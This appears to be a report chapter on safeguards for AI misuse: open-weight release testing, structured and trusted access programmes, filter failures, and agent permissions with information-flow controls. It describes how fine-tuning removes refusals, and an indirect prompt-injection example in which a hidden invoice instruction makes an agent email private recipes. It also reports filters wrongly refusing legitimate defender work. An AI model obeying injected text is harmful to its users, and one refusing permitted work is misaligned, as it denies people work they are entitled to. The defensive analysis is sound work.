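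A developer that only wants to publish one version of a model can filter the data once, so GRAM would save it little. The method is more useful to a company that wants to publish a model without virology and keep the full version on its own servers for vetted researchers. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 combinations. Dario Amodei named this research in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights as a possible way to make such models safer. But GRAM has not been used in any of Anthropic's production models, and the company is "not sure it ever will be". Nobody yet knows how well the separation survives the later training that makes a model follow instructions, which any agent would need.

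### Knowledge that a search tool can supply

An agent doesn't need to know a fact if it can look it up. Even if a developer had removed all battery research from the training data of the chemist's model, the agent could still use the paper-search tool to open a paper and copy the battery's capacity at −10 °C from a table.

O'Brien and colleagues measured this effect with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The models were tested both with and without the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, about as well as models trained on the unfiltered data.

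Circuit breaking worked better than filtering when the prompt supplied the dangerous information, because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject itself. Models with this safeguard often failed to answer even when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text.

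The test gave the models the right passage, which a real agent would have to find. A model that knows nothing about batteries may not know what to search for or which papers to trust, and it may not notice that an operating temperature of 298 °C must be a mistake. The experiment is therefore a good guide to how much a search tool helps with single facts, but it probably overstates how much one would help with a long project.

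O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person could use the same search tool without a model, so a model that only repeats what it finds adds little danger. This argument is weaker when an agent can read hundreds of papers and combine their results. Wallace and colleagues found that browser access was one of the main reasons their altered version of gpt-oss did better on biology tests.

### Testing the worst case before release

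Developers often judge the safety of an open-weight model by how often it refuses dangerous requests, but this is a poor guide to what an attacker could do after changing the weights. The ordinary version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. OpenAI therefore tried to make a dangerous version itself before publishing the model in 2025.

Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two versions, and trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity. The biology tests covered planning, practical laboratory knowledge and finding mistakes in experimental procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more. The cybersecurity tests used problems from hacking competitions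 and five simulated networks.

The researchers compared the altered model with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese companies. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, one of the open-weight models. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

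The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The altered model scored below o3 on the hacking problems, and neither model could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how these results informed the release. OpenAI first asked whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which it defines in biology as giving novices meaningful help with making known biological threats. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model stayed below this level. OpenAI then asked whether publishing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests. OpenAI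 published the weights, and Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to that decision.

The researchers probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what other open-weight models could already do, because they didn't give those models the same extra training. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could eventually do with gpt-oss itself. They used fairly simple scaffolds and small sets of training problems, and they didn't train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Anyone can now add a better scaffold to the published weights, which might correct some of the weaknesses that limited the model's performance in cybersecurity.

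The comparison with o3 was reassuring only because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level. Open-weight models are only months behind the best hosted ones, so developers can't count on a similar result for later releases. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level. Once a model reaches it, worst-case testing helps only if the developer is prepared to withhold the weights. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company doesn't publish versions it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds ways to reduce that risk sufficiently.

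### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that is unsure about a model can release it in stages, first running it on its own servers or giving it to a few testers, then publishing the weights. Until it publishes them, the developer can still correct the model or cancel the release. Moonshot AI planned such a delay for Kimi K3, and Z.ai planned one for GLM-5.3.

A hosted trial shows what ordinary users ask for and where the model makes mistakes. It shows much less about deliberate misuse, because an attacker can wait until the weights are released. Outside testers need to change the weights to test how well the safeguards resist tampering. The developer can give them copies, at the risk that one leaks, or let them work on its own computers.

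The length of the delay should depend on what defenders need to do. The two weeks that Z.ai allowed may be enough to find serious software flaws, but not to install the fixes everywhere, let alone to prepare for a new virus.

Modular training could make longer delays easier to accept. A developer could publish a model without its virology modules and decide whether to release them after further tests. Other developers could still make the delay pointless by publishing equally capable models in the meantime.

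## Restricted access to hosted models

A developer can let people use a model without giving them a copy of it. Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) calls this structured access and compares it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who can use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the use controls or building their own version without them. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could leave medical text out of the training data, or keep the model as it is and turn away people who want it for diagnosis.

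A provider that runs a model itself can answer one request, refuse the next and change the rules later. Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a model can't achieve this control. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it for anything.

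### How a provider screens users and requests

Suppose a small company tests hospital networks for weaknesses, with the hospitals' permission, and wants an agent to do some of this penetration testing. The filters on ordinary Claude accounts block such work, so the company would have to apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives vetted security workers access to Claude models with fewer restrictions.

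A company applying for access first has to prove that it exists by giving its legal name, address and registration number. If it has no major accreditation, Anthropic also asks for a registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates and evidence of recent work. Individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie, but they can apply only for the lowest of three tiers.

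The company also has to describe its work. Because it works for customers, it needs a second approval. This lets its staff use Claude and give the hospitals finished reports, but doesn't let the hospitals prompt the model. Anthropic can look up a certificate in a public register, but it can't easily check that every hospital will agree to every test, and a dishonest applicant could submit the same description.

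After Anthropic approves the company, classifiers still screen its requests. They block less than they do on an ordinary account, but the rules for every tier prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline. The model may also refuse a request because of its training, even if the classifiers allow it.

Anthropic keeps a record of requests and answers, for 30 days by default with its Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It can search this record for misuse that isn't apparent from any single request. For example, an attacker might ask for a list of a hospital's machines on Monday and for a way into one of them on Thursday. Customers with confidential data lose some privacy. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the record in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's software monitors it, and it already exempts some organisations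 from retention.

A provider can also limit how many people have access and how many requests they send. Anthropic caps the two higher tiers at 75 and 25 people per organisation, and if an organisation exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Limits on requests slow down anyone who wants to copy a model's abilities by collecting millions of its answers, though a determined company can spread the work over many accounts.

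Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. That stops further use, but the user keeps any code or report the model has already produced.

### The programmes of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic listed Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's documentation, filters didn't block these partners' requests. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

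Later that month Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, while Fable 5 was open to everyone and had filters on dangerous subjects. A US government order interrupted access to both in June. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November and are also a single model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. An older, weaker model answers blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Biologists can apply for Mythos through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

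OpenAI also started with a limited pilot, but it widened access within about two months. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added further levels of verification in April, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. By then it was opening the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. Passing the identity check doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says the company also considers the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

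*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers that OpenAI added in August to Daybreak, its broader programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters around the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to do better at certain security tasks.

OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-6 Astra, more tightly. In August, it delayed the release because of the model's hacking abilities. It began releasing Astra in September but limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, Axios reported, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

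| Programme | Who can get access | What it unlocks | Size and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations that Anthropic chose | Mythos models | About 50 members in April 2026, about 150 more in June; merged into the Cyber Verification Program in October |
| Fable | Anyone | The same model as Mythos, but with cyber and biology filters | Since June 2026 |
| Cyber Verification Program, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Since October 2026; no default limit on users |
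| Cyber Verification Program, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Since October 2026; up to 75 people each |
| Cyber Verification Program, Specialized Access | A few organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Since October 2026; up to 25 people each |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | Organisations and individuals | OpenAI models with fewer cyber restrictions | Since February 2026; thousands of people by April |
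| Daybreak Blue and Red | Approved organisations and individuals | GPT-5.6 Sol without separate filters (Blue) or GPT-5.6-Cyber (Red) | Since August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions | A small group of testers | Functions that the public version refuses | Since September 2026 |

Anthropic tested its tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt each of ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations five times per tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results. On an ordinary account, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other 4 succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives its success rate with no safeguards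 as 67.6%, which is the same within rounding.

The filters hardly reduce what the model can do for a user approved for Red Team Access, so keeping attackers out depends almost entirely on the vetting for that tier. Even Defense Access let through 8% of the attempts at a whole operation. An attacker with Defense Access could keep trying, but each blocked attempt would give Anthropic another reason to look at the account.

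OpenAI measured how often its models complied with requests for advanced cyber work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of the requests with its filters on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%. For these requests, the main barrier was GPT-5.6 Sol's training. OpenAI chose the requests from the most sensitive kinds of work, so the results are weak evidence of how the models handle the ordinary defensive tasks that Daybreak Blue is for.

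### Narrow or wide access

The two companies publicly disagreed in April 2026 about how many defenders should get these models. Gold reported for CNN, in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, that OpenAI was opening its programme to every vetted level of US government, from federal agencies to local offices. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company didn't believe it should be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". She wanted everyone who needs cyber defence to get help, not just the largest companies that can afford it. OpenAI also argues that defenders have little time before attackers use AI at scale.

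Anthropic argued for a slower rollout. In June it said that it lacked safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos's cyber abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had them. It chose partners whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Evidence from outside Anthropic also supported caution. Epoch AI compared results from about fifteen cyber tests and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in turning known flaws into working attacks.

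How widely to share access depends partly on where the flaws are. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update is safer, even if it has never had access to Mythos. A small group of software makers can protect many people this way, but they can't find a forgotten server in a hospital's basement or a mistake in software the hospital wrote for itself. To find those, the hospital or a company it hires needs access. However, each additional user could misuse the model or lose control of an account.

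Anthropic has since tried to let more customers benefit from the model without giving them direct access. In August it made Mythos 5 available inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer never prompts Mythos directly, so it is harder to steer the model towards an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes plans to put the model inside other companies' security products in the same way. Indirect access works well for a defined task such as scanning code, but less well for an investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for.

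By October the two companies' approaches had become more similar, with both giving wide access to some abilities and restricting access to the most dangerous ones. Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to many more vetted users, including individuals (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), while OpenAI limited Astra's strongest functions to a few testers.

Critics of structured access worry that it gives too much power to the companies that run the models. Shevlane replied that companies could let other bodies decide who gets access, or governments could regulate the companies. Anthropic's highest tier is a partial example, since the US government helps review applicants. This reduces Anthropic's control, but it may not reassure a power company in a country that has poor relations with the US.

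### Defenders who are wrongly refused

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders have found that leading models refuse legitimate work. Some refused requests have little to do with attacks. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer records a change. The filter blocked the request. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security writer who couldn't get Claude Code to discuss a worm that targeted Claude Code. These cases are examples of the kinds of mistake the filters make and don't measure how often they happen.

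Anthropic's figures suggest that its earlier filters blocked a lot of harmless work. In early testing, Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If that's true and users were making similar requests, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic had already expected the filters on another model, Opus 5, to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. But Opus 5 also needed less restriction, because Anthropic had avoided training it directly on offensive cyber tasks.

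The safeguards have little effect on many other users. On a test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. A virologist might notice them every day, but a chemist who wants a graph of battery capacity probably never would.

Trusted access programmes can correct wrongful refusals, but they can also wrongly refuse applicants. One security researcher complained on OpenAI's forum that the company's system kept rejecting him after he had passed its identity check, and that support staff couldn't escalate the problem (*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*). Anthropic's programme had accepted him immediately.

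Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access reviews. Hugging Face's staff couldn't have waited that long during the break-in. An organisation that might need such help therefore has to apply before it is attacked.

### The gap on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters didn't run on its human-feedback platforms, where people talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating prepared answers.

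The problem was caused by a software setting, meant only for Anthropic's internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find suspicious conversations without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside companies vetted the workers, and Anthropic concluded that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those companies, for example as a red-teamer, who tries to provoke harmful answers so that the developer can fix them.

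When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the workers had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

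The review is reassuring about ordinary workers but less so about an attacker who had taken a red-teaming job. The attacker's requests would have been among the 378 transcripts, and staff read only 30 of those (8%). Even if all 30 were harmless, misuse could plausibly account for nearly one in ten of the 378. Sonnet 5 may also have missed dangerous requests that looked innocent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, overlooked these platforms. It listed manual vetting of people exempted from the filters among the company's protections. Anthropic then rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It has since raised that rating to low, and now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

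Anthropic learned of another failure in April 2026 through an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

We know about both failures because Anthropic disclosed them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad, but hadn't expected the company to reveal them all. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards, so we can't tell whether other companies have had fewer failures or only disclosed fewer.

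### Screening when attackers are rare

Even a good check turns away mostly honest people if very few applicants are malicious. Suppose 10,000 people apply for trusted access and 10 of them plan to misuse it. The provider's check detects 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. It rejects 9 attackers and lets in 1, but it also rejects about 500 of the 9,990 genuine defenders. The chance that a rejected applicant is malicious is:

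9 ÷ (9 + 499.5) ≈ 1.8%

The provider could use a stricter check (third row of the table) or let rejected applicants appeal (fourth row). The stricter check detects 95% of attackers but also rejects 15% of defenders. The appeal is added to the original check and readmits 80% of the rejected defenders and 10% of the rejected attackers.

| Check | Attackers let in, on average | Defenders rejected | Share of rejected applicants who are malicious |
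|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | – |
| Original | 1 | About 500 | 1.8% |
| Stricter | 0.5 | About 1,500 | 0.6% |
| Original, with an appeal | 1.9 | About 100 | 7.5% |

The stricter check keeps out an average of 0.5 more attackers but rejects another 1,000 defenders. That could be worthwhile for a tier that unlocks attacks on power grids, where one attacker could do enormous damage. For malware analysis, the appeal process looks better because it helps 400 defenders while letting in about one more attacker. The real rates are unknown, and a skilled spy with a genuine company and certificates would be much harder to detect than an average attacker.

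The check also doesn't stop criminals from stealing accounts after approval. If one in 1,000 of the roughly 9,500 approved users has an account stolen each year, there will be about nine stolen accounts, compared with the one attacker who passed the original check. In that case, better account security could prevent more misuse than better vetting. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. Anthropic requires users of Defense Access to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it no longer allows long-lived keys in that tier. Such rules would have made it much harder for the activist who used stolen Claude keys to run a month-long campaign.

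Filters have the same base-rate problem as identity checks, because dangerous requests are rare among millions of harmless ones. They also can't determine what someone intends, as Anthropic found with the five biological researchers. A provider can at least consider the request and the user's identity together. A request to analyse a virus is less suspicious from a known vaccine laboratory than from an account opened yesterday with a stolen card.

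### When an open-weight model catches up

In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If one of them publishes the weights, the nine attackers the check rejected can download a similar model and use it if they can find computers to run it, so the check prevents much less harm. The 500 rejected defenders can download the model too, as Hugging Face's staff did with GLM-5.2, but a small hospital may not have the hardware or staff to run it.

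Providers therefore have good reason to relax their rules for abilities that open-weight models already offer and to keep strict rules for newer abilities. Their logs will still be useful, because some attackers will keep using hosted models that are stronger or easier to run. But the main benefit of restricting a model is the time it gives defenders before others can match it.

Defenders have used that time mostly to find flaws. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found about 5,500 more by October by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 were critical or high-severity. By then there were just over 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, or about 7 for every 100 flaws. The share of flaws repaired could be higher, since one patch can fix several and the figures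 come from only 33 organisations.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on 8 October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company began offering free scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to help protect systems such as power grids and water supplies. Even well-maintained software still has flaws that a stronger model can find. Mozilla had spent the year fixing Firefox with successive Claude models, and its engineer Brian Grinstead said Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding flaws.

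## Permissions and identity for agents

Model providers vet the people who use their most capable models, but an approved user's agent can still pay the wrong person or send a confidential file to a stranger. The organisation that runs the agent can limit such damage by controlling which tools the agent may call and with what inputs.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines authentication as confirming an entity's identity and authorisation as determining what that identity may do. An agent usually acts with authority that a person has delegated to it. The scope of the delegation is the set of actions and resources it covers. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the permissions its current task needs.

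### An hour with an invoice agent

Suppose a bakery uses an agent to pay its suppliers. At 9:00 the owner approves a credential that lasts an hour. It lets the agent read the folder of incoming invoices and pay any supplier on a list that only the owner can change. The agent can spend up to €1,000 per payment and €2,000 in total.

Each call passes through two checks. The scaffold compares the call with the owner's rules before it runs the tool. Then the service that receives the call, here the document store or the bank, checks that the credential is genuine, is still valid and covers the action.

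| Time | What the agent tries to do | Result | Where the decision falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | Read an invoice from the flour mill | Passes | Document store: the folder is in scope |
| 9:04 | Pay the mill €800 | Passes | Bank: the mill is on the list and the amount is within both limits |
| 9:10 | Open the staff salaries | Fails | Document store: the folder is out of scope |
| 9:15 | Pay an electrician €300 | Fails | Bank: the electrician is not on the list, though the owner can approve the payment |
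| 9:20 | Pay the packaging firm €1,400 | Fails | Bank: the amount is over the limit for one payment |
| 9:30 | Pay the dairy €900 | Passes | Bank: the total is now €1,700 |
| 9:40 | Pay the egg farm €500 | Fails | Bank: the total would reach €2,200 |
| 9:45 | Email the egg farm about the delay | Fails | Scaffold: the agent has no email tool |
| 10:01 | Read another invoice | Fails | Document store: the credential has expired |

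The bank can enforce the list and the limits only if the credential includes them. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe how such details get lost. A user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, but the software turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service then checks the credential correctly and delivers the message to any recipient. If the bakery's credential allowed "payments" in general, only the scaffold would enforce the list, and anyone who stole the credential could bypass the scaffold.

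The total limit also needs a shared record. If the agent passed its work to two other agents, each with its own €2,000 limit, they could spend €4,000 without either exceeding it. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the amount against both the single-payment limit and the total before issuing a single-use credential.

A lost connection causes a similar problem. If the bank doesn't answer the request to pay the dairy, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and trying again might pay twice. Banks can detect a repeat if both attempts carry the same reference number. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan after a failure, for example by splitting the payment in two, so that the reference numbers no longer match. The €900 should therefore stay reserved until the bank confirms whether the first payment went through.

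These limits cap the damage, but the agent could still pay a false invoice sent in the mill's name. The spending cap also applies to each credential separately, so if the bakery issues a new one every hour of an eight-hour day, the agent can spend €16,000 unless the bank also applies a daily limit.

Least privilege also depends on how the agent does the task. The agent could read the invoices with a program on the bakery's computer, or it could send them to an online service, for which it would need permission to disclose them. The second plan exposes more than the first, even if the owner cuts its permissions to the minimum. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that an agent should look for a plan that works within its existing permissions before it asks for more.

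An agent's owner might prefer to write "pay only our usual suppliers" and let the model interpret it. Attackers can trick a model into ignoring such instructions, and South and colleagues consider them too ambiguous to be the only safeguard. They suggest that a model translate the instruction into exact rules for the owner to check, but the owner may miss an error in a long list. The scaffold could also ask for approval whenever it can't determine whether an action is allowed, but people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

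### What a credential contains

South and colleagues based their design for agent credentials on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, widely used standards for online logins. OAuth already lets a calendar service, for example, read a customer's flight bookings from an airline. Their design uses three tokens, small digital records that services can verify.

The first token identifies the user. An identity provider such as Google issues and signs it, as in an ordinary login. The second describes the agent, which the user has registered with that provider, and can list the agent's abilities and limitations. The third is the delegation token. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two, so a bank can check which agent is acting and for whom. It also states what the agent may do and when the permission ends.

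The delegation token can include an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the user has revoked it. If the bakery's owner notices a problem at 9:35 and revokes the token, a bank that checks only the expiry time will accept it for another 25 minutes, whereas a bank that checks for revocation before every payment will refuse the next one. Neither bank can take back the €1,700 the agent has already paid to the mill and the dairy, and the agent keeps any invoices it has saved.

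Companies have developed related systems for payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction, according to *Provable Authority*, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have a standard for purchases made by agents.

Delegation tokens describe what an agent may do, but investigators may also need to know which agent took an action. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers for this purpose, with an "agent card" for further information. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea for individual instances of a system, such as a single chat session. The company that runs the agent would assign each instance a unique identifier and link that identifier to documentation about the system, records of past incidents,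 and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent creates several others, possibly at different companies, to make scam calls. The phone company records each calling agent's ID. When victims complain, investigators can follow the links back to the first agent and ask the company that ran it for the user's name. Tracing internet addresses might lead to the same person, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs would save time. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that IDs could also link agents that each do a harmless-looking part of a harmful task.

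A service can rely on an agent's ID only if nobody has altered it in transit, its stated author issued it, and it belongs to the agent presenting it. Digital signatures help verify the first two conditions. For the third, the company running the agent has to tie the ID to the agent's messages. Otherwise, an attacker could copy a reputable agent's ID. Even a genuine ID can contain mistakes, such as outdated documentation.

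Both designs create privacy risks. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider could track an agent across services and build a detailed profile of its user. Chan and colleagues add that advertisers could track a long-running agent's ID much as they track people with cookies, and that governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an ID. One remedy is to give an agent a different pseudonym at each service. Another is a credential that reveals only selected facts, such as the agent's permission to spend €800, but South and colleagues note that developers would need to do more work to make revocation reliable at scale.

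### Permissions that are dangerous together

Suppose the owner now gives the agent two more permissions. It can read the bakery's contracts and recipes so that it can compare invoices with agreed prices, and it can send email to ask suppliers about mistakes. Each permission is reasonable, but together they allow the agent to send the recipes to anyone.

An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in an invoice, a technique called indirect prompt injection. The model receives the invoice as text along with the owner's instructions, and may follow the hidden instructions too. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites real cases in which attackers used prompt injection to get into private GitHub repositories. The usual checks don't stop such an attack, because the agent has permission to read the recipes and send email.

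Information-flow control adds rules about where data came from and where it may go. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) uses two labels. One marks data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything the agent writes is untrusted if any of its sources is, and only people who may read every source may read it. For example, suppose the owner, the accountant and the mill may read an invoice, and the owner, the accountant and the head baker may read a recipe. Only the owner and the accountant may read a text based on both, and the text is untrusted because the invoice came from outside.

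Two rules cover most dangerous tool calls. The agent can take an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if untrusted text has not influenced the decision. It can send an email if untrusted text has not influenced the decision or if every recipient is allowed to read the contents. An email that sends private recipes to a stranger because of hidden instructions in an invoice meets neither condition.

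The first rule, applied strictly, would make the invoice agent useless, because it has to read invoices before it can pay them. Some systems therefore hide untrusted text from the model that makes the plan. That model can pass an invoice to a second, isolated model that extracts the amount. The bakery could then require the payee to come from the owner's list but accept the amount from the invoice, since the bank's limits cap the loss if the amount is false.

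If the main model must read untrusted text, the owner can approve each later action or endorse the text as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks. Endorsing the email once replaces ten approvals, but the owner no longer reviews each action and may miss a problem.

### How much security and usefulness

Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier systems with such rules completed up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work. Their system, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when it plans. Compared with FIDES, an earlier system, it completed up to 9% more tasks without human help and cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. But they counted approvals only in tasks that the agent completed, and assumed that a person would always approve, so the count measures how often the agent interrupts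 someone and doesn't measure whether that person would make good decisions.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used the AgentDojo benchmark to compare FIDES's rules with a second set that checks the origin of each input to a tool call. Attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time with only the benchmark's built-in defence, 3.1% with a filter on tool calls, 0.6% with FIDES's rules and 0.9% with the second set. Without attacks, the agent completed 33.2% of its tasks under FIDES's rules and 62.5% under the second set.

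The second set therefore let through about three more attacks per thousand, which is within the stated uncertainty, and the agent completed almost twice as many tasks under it. The second set looks like the better choice for most businesses. A company with military secrets might still prefer FIDES's rules if it can accept an agent that fails two tasks in three.

Real attacks may succeed more often than these tests suggest. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, labelled a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, but a real company doesn't know in advance which field an attacker will use. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the tools themselves are trustworthy, which is a strong assumption when agents use free tools written by strangers. Zhou and Zhang note that a tool could start forwarding data to an outside service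 without any change in its name or inputs.

Labels can also miss indirect influence. An invoice might lead the agent to save a note that the mill has changed its terms, and the agent might act on that note a week later. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built a system that traces such influence through meaning, decisions and memory. In tests with 400 scenarios, it detected the spread of untrusted data substantially better than a FIDES-style system. However, it analyses records afterwards, so it could help the bakery find out why the agent made a bad payment but couldn't prevent the payment.

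### Current practice

The Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand have issued guidance on AI agents. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The records look normal because a trusted agent made every change. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions misuses a program that has many.

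The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, a new check for every request, and human approval for high-impact actions. They also want organisations to stop agents from changing their own permissions. Any of these measures could have limited the attack on the procurement agent. For now, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably exclude paying suppliers without a person's approval.

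Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework helps an organisation choose controls based on what an agent can do, such as run code or make payments. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) attributes the framework to GovTech, the government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. An organisation lists the risks of each ability, scores them from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and adopts controls for those that reach its own thresholds. The controls have three levels: basic ones that every system must have, standard ones that organisations can adapt, and further ones for high-risk systems.

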